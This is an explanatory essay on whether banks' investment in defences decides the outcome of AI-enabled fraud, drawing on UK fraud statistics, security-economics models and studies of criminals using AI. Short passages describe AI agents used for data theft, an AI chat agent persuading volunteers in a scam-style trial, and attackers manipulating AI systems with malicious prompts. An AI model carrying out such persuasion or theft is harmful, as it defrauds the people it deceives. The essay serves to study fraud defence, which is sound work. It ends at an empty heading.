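# Does Defender Investment Decide the Outcome of AI-Enabled Fraud?

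## What does it mean to say that defender investment decides the outcome?

Financial fraud is theft by deception. A criminal takes money from a bank account, a card or a lender by impersonating someone, or persuades the owner to hand it over. Both sides now use artificial intelligence. Criminals use it to write scam messages in many languages, forge documents and imitate voices and faces. Banks use it to pick out fraudulent payments among millions of honest ones. Observers disagree about which side gains more. A common answer is that it depends on the defender, because institutions that pay for good defences come out ahead, those that don't fall behind, and spending varies widely.

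British figures for 2025 show why people look beyond the technology for an answer. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly count by the trade body of British banks, losses from payments that the account holder never approved fell by 5 per cent, while losses from payments that criminals tricked the account holder into making rose by 19 per cent. Both criminals and defenders had AI tools. Riehle, summarising the 2026 threat assessment by the EU police agency Europol, lists more convincing and more personal scams among the effects of generative AI. Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, observed that the innovations that help criminals also help the people fighting them. If AI gave a general advantage to either side, both kinds of loss ought to have moved in the same direction.

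### Kinds of fraud and the defences against them

Bankers sort payment fraud by who gave the order to pay. In unauthorised fraud, a third party gives it without the account holder's consent. Nearly all of these cases involve cards, and most are remote purchases, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online or by phone. In most of the cases that don't involve cards, a criminal gets into the victim's online, mobile or telephone banking.

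In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into ordering the payment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) divides this into two cases, which UK Finance calls malicious redirection and malicious payee. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay somebody real but the money goes to a criminal. For example, a house buyer gets a fake message with new bank details for the solicitor and sends the deposit there. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the account the victim chose, but the reason for paying is false, such as a phone, investment fund or fiancé that does not exist.

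Other frauds begin when a criminal opens an account. They may apply for credit in a real person's name with stolen or forged documents, or invent a person by mixing real details with made-up ones. Such synthetic identities are hard to catch with traditional checks, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI*. They also appeal to criminals because there is no real account holder to notice a strange payment and complain.

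Identity checks are the defence at this point. The bank compares the application with official documents and records. If the customer applies remotely, the bank may also ask for a photo of their face and run liveness detection, which checks that the face belongs to a real person present at that moment.

Once an account is open, the bank monitors its transactions. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services, early monitoring systems applied fixed rules. Banks then added predictive models, which learn from past transactions to estimate the risk of new ones, and graph analytics, which map the links between people and accounts and so can expose a ring whose payments look innocent individually. Some banks are now trying generative models, which can process free text, recordings and images together and generate possible explanations for an analyst of why a payment looks wrong. Barr pointed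 out that a bank can examine both who is sending the money and what sort of account is about to receive it.

Bank fraud controls produce false alarms. Stricter settings stop more thieves but also more honest customers, so tighter security annoys customers. Barr suspected that the customers criminals most want to reach are also the ones who least want extra steps.

The remaining defences are aimed at the customer. Banks show warnings before a payment goes out, and British banks run a service called confirmation of payee, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account.

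### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that defender investment decides the outcome has its clearest statement in computer security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) responds to research on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. Earlier researchers had argued that defenders gain once both sides invest heavily. Murphy and Stone replied that this helps only defenders who do invest. Large technology firms do, but many other companies do not. In a UK government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. Such firms have often got by because attacks needed skilled people, who were too scarce to spend time on unattractive targets. AI makes each extra attack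 cheaper, so being an unattractive target protects these firms less.

Sellers of anti-fraud software apply the idea to banking with fewer qualifications. In a UK Finance (2026) article, Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin attributed the fall in unauthorised losses to continued investment in detection and controls. Harry did not compare firms that spent heavily with firms that spent little, so the fall could have other causes.

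The claim can mean three different things. The modest version is that a bank that invests more loses less than it otherwise would against the same criminals. The explanatory version is that investment accounts for most of the difference in outcomes between banks, so that someone who knew only how much each bank invests could largely guess which ones lose heavily. The decisive version is that the arrival of AI lowers fraud losses if defenders invest enough and raises them otherwise.

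An invented example shows how these claims differ. Suppose two similar banks each lose £10 million a year before AI arrives. Afterwards, the bank that invested heavily loses £12 million a year and the other loses £20 million. Investment explains the whole gap between them, so the explanatory claim holds. The decisive claim fails because AI has increased losses at both banks; for it to hold, the heavy investor would have to lose less than £10 million. The modest claim could hold when the other two fail, for example if heavy investment cuts losses by a tenth while a change in criminals' preferred methods moves them by half.

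Even the modest claim is hard to test. Companies often buy protection after an attack, and large companies both attract more attacks and spend more on defence, so spending and break-ins rise together in raw data. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, showed how simple statistics produce this spurious result. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, addressed the problem using a compulsory survey of Israeli firms from 2020–21. It studied the 993 firms that knew of security guidance the government had issued in 2017. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance had probably strengthened their defences before the attacks, so the study used full implementation as a marker of earlier investment. Firms with more precautions reported more incidents in the raw data, but the relationship reversed when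 the analysis used this marker. For the riskiest firms, large ones with online sales and cloud services, adopting six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80 per cent to 42 per cent.

That is good evidence that precautions work, but it applies only loosely to bank fraud. The survey left out finance, and it counted the attacks a firm had to handle, including failed ones, rather than the money lost. A firm that implements more than 140 pages of official guidance is probably also careful in other ways, and the method counts the benefits of that care as effects of the precautions.

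### Budget, quality, data and protection

People who talk about investment in fraud defence tend to conflate four things. The size of the budget is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor guide to prevention because some of what a bank spends on fraud doesn't prevent any. For example, British banks reimbursed £354 million to victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, but UK Finance notes that the stolen money still ends up with criminal gangs.

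The quality of defender investment refers to the defences the money buys. Banks introduced one-time passcodes, short codes sent to the customer's phone, to confirm that the cardholder is making the purchase. Criminals responded by talking customers into reading the codes out. The codes were still useful, since UK Finance credits them with reducing the average loss per case, but a bank that relied on them to keep thieves out would have overestimated its defences, whatever its budget.

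Defenders also need data, which money cannot always buy. A detection model is trained on recorded frauds, and a single bank sees only its own part of most schemes. When UK Finance and a large online platform tested whether shared intelligence could improve the screening of adverts, detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30 per cent. No bank could have achieved that alone, because the adverts run on somebody else's site. Defender investment should include the data an institution gathers and contributes, along with its money, its staff and the inconvenience it imposes on customers, but not data that others hold and will not share.

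Protection is an outcome, the share of attempted fraud that fails. Using it to measure investment makes the claim that investment decides the outcome true by definition, since well-protected banks naturally lose less. The usual measures of protection also depend on what criminals do. Losses are low at a bank that nobody attacks, and the value of fraud prevented rises when attacks increase. UK Finance interprets the 11 per cent rise in prevented fraud in 2025 partly as a sign of heavier attacks.

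### Rival explanations

The outcome may depend on whether a working control exists for the type of fraud, whatever the defender's budget. Confirmation of payee can catch a redirected house deposit, because the name on the criminal's account doesn't match the intended payee's. It does nothing against an investment scam, where the victim trusts the payee and, as UK Finance notes, is likely to pay regardless of warnings. These scams also tend to start with small payments that look normal to transaction monitoring. In 2025 losses from impersonation and invoice scams fell, while every kind of malicious payee fraud, including investment scams, reached a record. Investment may still decide the outcome over decades, since somebody had to pay for confirmation of payee and somebody may yet pay for a control that works on investment scams. But it does little to explain one bank's losses this year, because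 the bank can't yet buy such a control.

The outcome may also depend on who bears the loss. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) works out one consequence of the American rule that a bank must refund a consumer, beyond the first $50, when a thief moves money electronically. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and collect the refund. The duty to refund therefore forces banks to keep password-only transfers reversible, and to ask for identification in person, or a card and PIN in front of a camera, before money can leave irreversibly. British policy on scams follows similar reasoning. The FCA explained the reimbursement rule of October 2024 partly as a way to encourage the payment industry to invest further in prevention. If this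 is right, investment affects the outcome, but the liability rule determines how much is invested. The liability rule might also explain why investment is missing in some places. Two thirds of APP cases start online, and UK Finance, which has an obvious interest in sharing the cost, complains that banks are the only sector with a duty to reimburse.

Fraud may also move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. When one bank has strong defences, criminals turn to a weaker bank, use another payment channel, or target customers directly. When UK Finance released its figures, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, another vendor, said criminals in Britain had adapted, "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people". Under displacement, the modest claim can be true of each bank while the country as a whole gains nothing.

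Finally, criminals may lack things that AI does not supply. Florêncio and Herley trace what happens to a stolen $9,000. The thief sends it from the victim's account to a money mule, a person who passes on stolen money, often believing the job is legitimate. The mule keeps $900 and wires the thief $8,100 in an irreversible transfer. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost the same $8,100 that the thief gained. Banks freeze mules' accounts quickly, so thieves need a steady supply of new mules. *Phishing and Money Mules* uses the same argument to explain that stolen passwords sell so cheaply because there are far more of them than there are mules to move the money.

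Recent research on criminals' use of AI gives this explanation some support. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found little disruption so far. It lists cashing out and dull administrative work among the barriers to growth. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) sorted nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread by the stage of fraud they serve. Generative AI had spread through the communities that trade in know-how but had hardly reached those focused on forging identities, attacking banks and laundering the proceeds. Forum posts are an imperfect measure, since a gang with a good laundering tool has little reason to discuss it with strangers. The shortage of labour may also ease. The romance scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025)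 depend on large coerced workforces, but a language model can chat with victims, and all 34 insiders interviewed about AI mentioned it in their daily operations.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be partly true at once, and the British split of 2025 fits more than one of them. Telling them apart requires evidence that we would expect from one explanation but not from investment alone.

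| What might decide the outcome | What we should then find | What we should find if investment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a working control exists | Results differ by type of fraud within the same bank, for heavy and light spenders alike | Heavy spenders do better on every type, scams included |
| Who bears the loss | Spending and losses shift after a change in the liability rule, with no change in technology | Banks under the same rule still differ widely, in line with what they put in |
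| Displacement | Losses fall at the bank that invests and rise at its neighbours or in another channel | Total losses fall as more banks invest |
| Limits on criminals | Losses follow the supply of mules and recruits; cheaper fakes change little, even at weak banks | Cheaper fakes quickly raise losses at weak banks and not at strong ones |

Displacement and missing controls are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because under either one losses from scams can grow while losses from unauthorised fraud fall. Looking at when and where scams grow helps to distinguish them. If criminals turned to scams because unauthorised fraud had become harder to commit, scams should grow fastest just after banks tighten their controls on unauthorised payments, and more slowly in countries that have not tightened them. If scams grow because nothing yet stops them, they should grow whether or not a country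 has tightened those controls.

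## Why would the result of a contest depend on how much the defender spends?

Economists model contests between an attacker and a defender with a contest success function, a formula for an attack's expected success based on what each side invests. In the simplest version, from Gordon Tullock's work on how people compete for political favours, the attacker's chance of success equals the attacker's share of the total investment. If the attacker invests a and the defender invests d, the chance is a/(a + d).

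An attacker who invests 1 against a defender's 4 therefore succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If AI makes the attacker's investment five times as effective and the defender changes nothing, the success rate rises to 5/9, or 56 per cent. If the defender's investment also becomes five times as effective, the rate returns to 5/25, or 20 per cent.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an article on how rivals allocate limited resources, recommends Tullock's formula for problems of cybersecurity investment, where success comes in degrees and each extra unit of effort helps a little less than the one before. But the formula can't be evidence that defender investment decides the outcome, because it assumes this. It has no term for the type of fraud, the liability rule or other banks' defenses. It also ignores scale, so investments of 1 and 4 give the same result as investments of 1,000 and 4,000.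 Yet a bank that can check every payment is surely in a different position from one that can check only a handful, even if criminals' efforts have grown in proportion.

### Growth on both sides

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both investments grow together. It allows the contest success function to take any form and uses it to define two measures of the offense-defense balance. Ratio-for-success fixes the result the attacker wants and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacker investment that would achieve it. Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio between the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success at that ratio. A higher value of either measure means an easier attack, and either can change as the defender invests more. Under Tullock's formula, neither changes. For example, an attacker who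 matches the defender's investment wins half the time, whether each side spends £1 or £1 billion.

Their model of a cyberattack behaves differently. It concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The expected number of usable flaws is 10 × p × (1 − p).

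| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 9% |

The middle column agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, A × (N − D)/N, where N is the number of flaws and A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender have put in enough effort to find. With N at 10 and both efforts at 1, 5, 9.5 and 9.9, the formula gives the same four figures. The last column also assumes that finding one flaw does not affect the chance of finding another. It matters most if a single flaw can ruin the defender. When both sides find 95 per cent of the flaws, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is about half what it was when they found 10 per cent, but the attacker still has a way in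 more than a third of the time.

Ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To get one useful flaw on average, an attacker must find 10/(10 − D) flaws, where D is the number the defender has found. If the defender has found five, the attacker must find two, which takes only 40 per cent of the defender's effort. If the defender has found nine, the attacker must find all ten, and if the defender has found more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

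Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the curve with two mechanisms. The first, which they call gap exploitation, occurs at low investment. The two sides rarely find the same flaws, so when both invest more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. At high investment, the defender reaches saturation. It has covered nearly every way in, so further searching by the attacker mostly finds flaws the defender has already repaired. A border wall shows the same pattern, since a wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because attackers can go around it. France's Maginot Line did not extend to the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion took advantage of the gap.

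They treat AI tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment, so the effect of AI depends on where the two sides start. Suppose each side has a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw, and AI lets them raise it to 0.95. If the defender keeps up with the attacker, the expected number of useful flaws falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. If the defender stays at 0.5, it rises to 4.75. In this case, the defender's investment decides whether AI helps or hurts them. Now suppose AI raises both chances from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected number rises from 0.9 to 2.5 even though the defender has kept up. To be no worse off than before, the defender would have to find 82 per cent of the flaws.

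In the model, no new flaws appear and the two sides' discoveries are independent. New flaws would delay saturation. The defender would do better if both sides tended to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may well cause. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, and expect defenders to win in the long run if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

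Some contests never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, then ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty, so equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker. The ship could be safe only behind a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

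They left deception for future work and named phishing among the cases worth studying. Screening payments for fraud looks much like missile defence. If a bank's checks stop 80 per cent of fraudulent payments, and both attempts and checks increase tenfold, ten times as many thefts get through. Adding checks to match the attempts only keeps the catch rate at 80 per cent. To reduce thefts, the bank has to raise the share of fraudulent payments its checks catch or find a way to reduce the number of attempts.

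### How much a rational firm spends

These models treat the defender's investment as a given, but in practice someone chooses it, and whatever drives that choice also affects the outcome.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. A firm holds information that would cost it L if thieves got in. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending lowers that probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should therefore spend until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

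"The Economics of Information Security Investment" includes a formula in which the chance of a breach is v/(αz + 1), where v is the initial chance, z is the additional dollars spent and α measures how productive the spending is. Take the paper's own figures of a $400,000 loss and an α of 0.00001. If an attack is otherwise certain to succeed, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss, which cuts the chance of a breach only to 50 per cent. If the initial chance is 50 per cent, the firm should spend about $41,000 and accept a remaining chance of 35 per cent. At 25 per cent or below, it should spend nothing more, even though its expected loss may be as high as $100,000, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar.

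Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formula, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. This ceiling has become a rule of thumb. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to applying the model, reports that mathematicians extended the rule to a large class of formulas, while others found exceptions. In one exception, according to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), the best amount approaches half the expected loss.

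Gordon and Loeb's model implies that some firms will rationally leave themselves exposed. In its other family of formulas, very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect, and a firm with the same $400,000 at stake spends nothing if the initial chance of a breach is below roughly 10 per cent or above roughly 70 per cent. If AI makes an old system much easier to break into, its owner might therefore stop defending it.

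A firm's budget can also fall while its protection improves. Suppose AI makes the first firm's defences four times as productive. By the same formula, its best level of spending falls from $100,000 to $75,000, and its chance of a breach falls from 50 to 25 per cent. A ranking by budget would put this firm below a rival that spends more and suffers twice as many breaches.

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, so criminals in their model don't react to anything the firm does. The model excludes catastrophic losses and counts only the firm's own losses. A later version, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes, adds the harm to other people, and this raises the amount of spending that would be best for society. Liability rules determine how much of a fraud loss a bank counts as its own.

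In recent models that involve AI, the defender also sometimes chooses to spend nothing. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, considers a firm that gives AI systems access to its data and must decide how much to spend on protecting them. The chance of a breach follows Tullock's formula, with the scale of the firm's AI use in the attacker's place. If the severity of a breach multiplied by the capability of the AI is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Choi stresses that this leaves only the additional risk from AI undefended, and doesn't mean a breach is certain.

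Above the threshold, spending rises with the stakes. When the product is 4, the firm spends one unit on defence for each unit of AI it uses, has a 50 per cent chance of a breach and expects to lose 2 units. When the product is 9, it spends two units, has a 33 per cent chance of a breach and expects to lose 3 units. A survey of firms in this model would therefore find that the heaviest spenders had fewer breaches but lost the most money, even though every firm got good value from its spending.

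*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds an attacker who watches the defender and responds. The defender protects an AI system that attackers try to manipulate with malicious prompts. It first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and how much on repairing damage quickly, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Depending on the costs, the defender's best plan may be to pay for both, one, or neither. Faster repair can be worth buying even when it doesn't make a break-in less likely, because it gives the attacker less time to profit.

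### Why criminals leave weak targets alone

A defender who spends nothing on security may still escape harm. Herley (2016) observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users neglect most precautions and yet escape regular harm. There are too few criminals to attack everyone, since two billion users would outnumber even two million criminals a thousand to one. Criminals who want money also have to make a profit after covering all their costs, including those of finding victims and turning access into cash.

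Some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, cost hardly any more when they go to twice as many people, so everybody needs a defence against them. Most kinds of attack take effort for each victim, so the criminal needs a way to tell in advance who is worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. He must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Such signs are rare. Herley points out that a positive mammogram, after decades of research, is only about 14 times as common in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't.

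According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, criminals who put effort into each victim need people whose value is well above average and visible from outside. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) finds that when attackers go after everybody at once, their profit depends on the total effort the whole population puts into defence, so a careless user can be safe because most other people are too much trouble to attack. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth.

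As long as these limits hold, defender investment explains little about who loses money, since weak and strong targets alike go unattacked. AI loosens these limits by making each attempt cheaper. If an attempt costs a tenth as much, Herley's criminal can make a profit with one success in 200, and the sign he relies on need only be about 50 times as common among good victims as among other people. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) demonstrated attacks in which language models did work for each victim that previously needed an expert. The paper described these attacks as probably still too expensive to be profitable, but predicted that this would change soon because models keep getting cheaper. Defender investment could therefore matter more in the future, although the shortage of money mules still limits how many victims criminals can profit from.

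### When defence attracts attack

Criminals also react to the defences they meet. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a contest in which AI both makes attacks more powerful and makes the defender's existing tools less effective, for example by learning to evade a detection system. Evasion is useless against a defender who has no detection system, so a defender who buys one gives the attacker a new reason to use AI.

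This example uses invented numbers in Bono's formula to show the effect. Without AI, an attack on an undefended target succeeds half the time. AI then doubles the power of the attack and halves the value of each unit of defence.

| Defender's investment | Success without attacker AI | Success with attacker AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
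| 4 | 17% | 40% | 23 points |
| 20 | 5% | 15% | 11 points |

Investment helps the defender in every row, with or without attacker AI. But AI helps the attacker more against a moderate defence than against either no defence or a strong one. A bank that improves its controls a little may therefore face more sophisticated criminals and benefit less from the improvement than its past losses would suggest. Bono finds that both sides eventually settle at a stable level, as long as attacker AI doesn't wear down defences too quickly.

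At that level of investment, the formula for the chance of a breach contains the price of defence, the value at stake, the quality of the defender's data and the strength of the attacker's AI, but not the investment itself. Other things equal, a firm with four times as much to lose is half as likely to be breached, because the higher stakes lead it to spend more. If the same is true of banks, other causes affect the outcome through investment, and knowing a bank's spending adds little to what we could learn from its stakes, costs and data.

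Bono's main result applies to a defender that must divide a fixed capacity to analyse warning signs among several entry points. With ten entry points, the attacker's effort is ten times as effective, relative to the defender's, as it would be with one. This disadvantage disappears if everything the defender learns at one point improves detection at the others. Even if only a tenth of each signal carries over, the disadvantage falls from tenfold to about fivefold.

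Bono then argues, without a formal proof, that firms spend too much on their own defences, which partly divert attackers to other targets, and too little on pooling information, which helps everyone. This is a criticism of the idea that the way to remedy fraud is for each bank to spend more.

### Will defenders simply adapt?

Some writers think that people alarmed by cheap attacks are making the same mistake as those who predicted economic collapse as oil ran out, who projected rising prices but ignored the substitutes that high prices would bring onto the market. Similarly, a forecast that multiplies the number of attacks by today's success rate leaves out how defenders will respond. If £10,000 worth of AI-generated scams could take £10 million from a bank, the bank would buy any protection that cost less than that. On this view, the projected loss is the most the new attack could cost the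 bank, and a larger projected loss justifies more spending on protection.

Critics reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that adequate protection will stay cheap compared with the attack. If it doesn't, defenders may have to abandon activities that used to be profitable. Two sides that adapt at about the same rate can stay in balance for a long time, but a sudden jump in attackers' abilities may settle the contest before defenders respond. Supporters of the argument accept that some extra cost will remain, but maintain that most projections greatly overstate it.

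In Gordon and Loeb's formula, a firm facing a certain loss of $400,000 spends $100,000 on protection, as the argument predicts, but still expects to lose $200,000. Adapting cuts the total cost of the attack by only a quarter, to $300,000, so the reassurance can be weak. The argument also works only if the party able to buy the protection would bear the loss. Sudden change is at least less dangerous in fraud than in war or terrorism, because a bank can usually survive a bad year and improve its defences in the next.

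### When spending would decide the outcome

These models suggest that defender investment would settle the result only under four conditions. Criminals must find weak institutions worth attacking, or those institutions will fare as well as strong ones. Institutions must differ in what they invest for reasons other than how much they stand to lose, or the stakes will explain the outcome just as well. The useful defences must be ones that a single institution can buy, unlike pooled data. The most demanding condition is that the defender can cover every weakness, because only then can enough spending bring the attacker's chances close to zero, whatever the attacker spends.

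Majumdar and Chavan set out three conditions for complete coverage: testing must always have some minimum chance of finding each remaining weakness, every weakness found must get a repair that works, and later changes must not undo earlier repairs. If these conditions hold and the set of weaknesses is finite, the defender will eventually cover all of it. The time this takes grows slowly with the size of the set. If each round of testing has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given weakness, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of covering 1,000 weaknesses, and 277 rounds are enough for 10,000. In practice, each weakness would probably also be harder to find in a larger set, so coverage would take longer.

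If new weaknesses keep appearing, the defender eventually repairs each one, but some weakness is always open, and a persistent attacker needs only one. More spending shortens the time each weakness stays open but never closes them all at once, so the outcome depends on the attacker's speed as well as the defender's budget.

Fraud exploits both limited and unlimited sets of weaknesses. A bank's payment software has a limited number of flaws at any moment, though each update may add more. Criminals can invent an unlimited number of stories to tell customers, and a warning about one doesn't stop them from using another. One-time passcodes did not meet the requirement that repairs last, because criminals found a way around them.

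Even when the set of possible attacks is endless, a defender can sometimes guard a point that every attack has to pass. Majumdar and Chavan allow for this with repairs that cover a whole family of related attacks. Every scam ends with money arriving in an account that a criminal can use, and a country has far fewer suspicious accounts than possible scam stories. But criminals keep recruiting money mules and opening new accounts.

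## How far has AI cut the cost of committing fraud?

AI could make weak institutions worth attacking if it cuts the cost of each fraud enough. A fraud has several stages: finding a target, making contact, persuading somebody to act, getting past any identity checks and moving the money out of reach. Researchers have mostly measured these stages one at a time, and the clearest savings are in writing and conversation.

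### Finding targets and making contact

Criminals often choose their targets from stolen data, and AI helps them collect and sort it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described a criminal who used Claude to sift data from infected computers and profile victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords left in the code and ran an online shop that sold stolen card records with their owners' personal details. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data that belonged to about 200 customers of one software company. Data like this could show which people are worth attacking, which Herley thought criminals could rarely tell in advance. Neither report measures how much extra money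 the data brought in.

Contacting potential victims was cheap before generative AI. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes a ready-made kit for setting up fake websites from templates, which doesn't require AI. In 20 days, criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites aimed at more than a million potential victims. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that a purchased identity for a dating or social media profile cost $70 to $100, and one had heard that a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200.

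AI helps mainly with language at this stage. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders interviewed about AI described its routine use to translate messages and improve their tone, which let workers approach people in Arabic, Spanish or French. Fewer than 35 per cent described using it to generate opening messages automatically.

### Persuading the victim

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people who had given their university and field of interest beforehand. Generic emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click a link. Emails tailored to the recipient got 54 per cent to click, whether human experts or AI alone had tailored them, and AI emails with some human editing got 56 per cent.

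Criminals used to choose between cheap generic messages and expensive tailored ones. If AI makes a tailored email as cheap as a generic one, each click costs less than a quarter of what it did. With about 25 people in each group, the click rates near 54 per cent could be off by 20 points either way, but the gap between tailored and generic emails is too wide to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that clicks don't measure losses, because the criminal still has to get money out of the account. Researchers can't easily go further, because testing tailored attacks on the people they target raises ethical problems. For that reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate how suspicious emails looked.

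The trial in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* came closer to a real scam. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, a person and an AI agent, believing both were human. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI agent more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

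That comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not scammers with months of practice. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI agent recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app to the other. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also very different from sending a stranger one's savings. However, developers have since released much stronger models than the ones this agent used.

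AI could save a lot of labour in fraud. In one scam company of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff did the scripted work of finding victims and winning their trust. But many of these workers are trafficking victims who cost their captors little, so their share of the cost is smaller than their share of the staff. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to AI models. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues instead that generative tools removed the limit that staffing had placed on these scams. The interviews with insiders ended in 2025 and model prices have kept falling, so the cost comparison may have changed. All 145 insiders described handing the victim to senior specialists for the last step, when the large payments are made, because they considered it too important to leave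 to software.

The AI companies' own investigations mostly show criminals using AI as an assistant. Stubbs, an investigator at OpenAI, described criminals fitting AI into existing scam methods. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the cases it had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, partly by hand and partly with an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. AI may therefore help gangs switch between stories, which would make it less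 useful to train customers to recognise any particular one.

These reports are selective. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Each company sees only what criminals do with its own models, and OpenAI has found that some criminals use models from several companies. Both companies also have a reason to present their safeguards as effective.

AI helps potential victims too. OpenAI estimated in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to carry them out. That ratio is hard to convert into money lost or saved, because a criminal can reuse one script on thousands of people, while each person who checks a message protects only themselves.

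### The Hong Kong video call

In the best-known AI fraud, in early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices, and the employee sent the criminals the money they asked for.

The loss was almost certainly about US$25 million, although sources disagree. Barr gives it as $25 million, citing a CNN report. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or US$3.2 million, but its footnote cites an earlier CNN headline with the figure "$25 million". An American broadcaster would normally mean US dollars, so Jagtiani and colleagues seem to have misread the sum as Hong Kong dollars and converted it.

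The price of the fake hardly matters in a fraud that large. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol report of criminals willing to pay $16,000 for a custom deepfake, which is less than a thousandth of the $25 million Arup lost. A gang that expected to steal that much could have afforded a far more expensive fake. Cheaper deepfakes matter more for frauds worth a few thousand dollars, where a $16,000 fake would cost more than the criminals could steal.

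Good defences can also cost little. Barr describes a call to a Ferrari executive from a convincing imitation of the chief executive's voice, down to his southern Italian accent. The executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer, and the fraud failed. We can therefore infer little about either company's security spending from Arup's loss and Ferrari's escape.

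### Passing identity checks and moving the money

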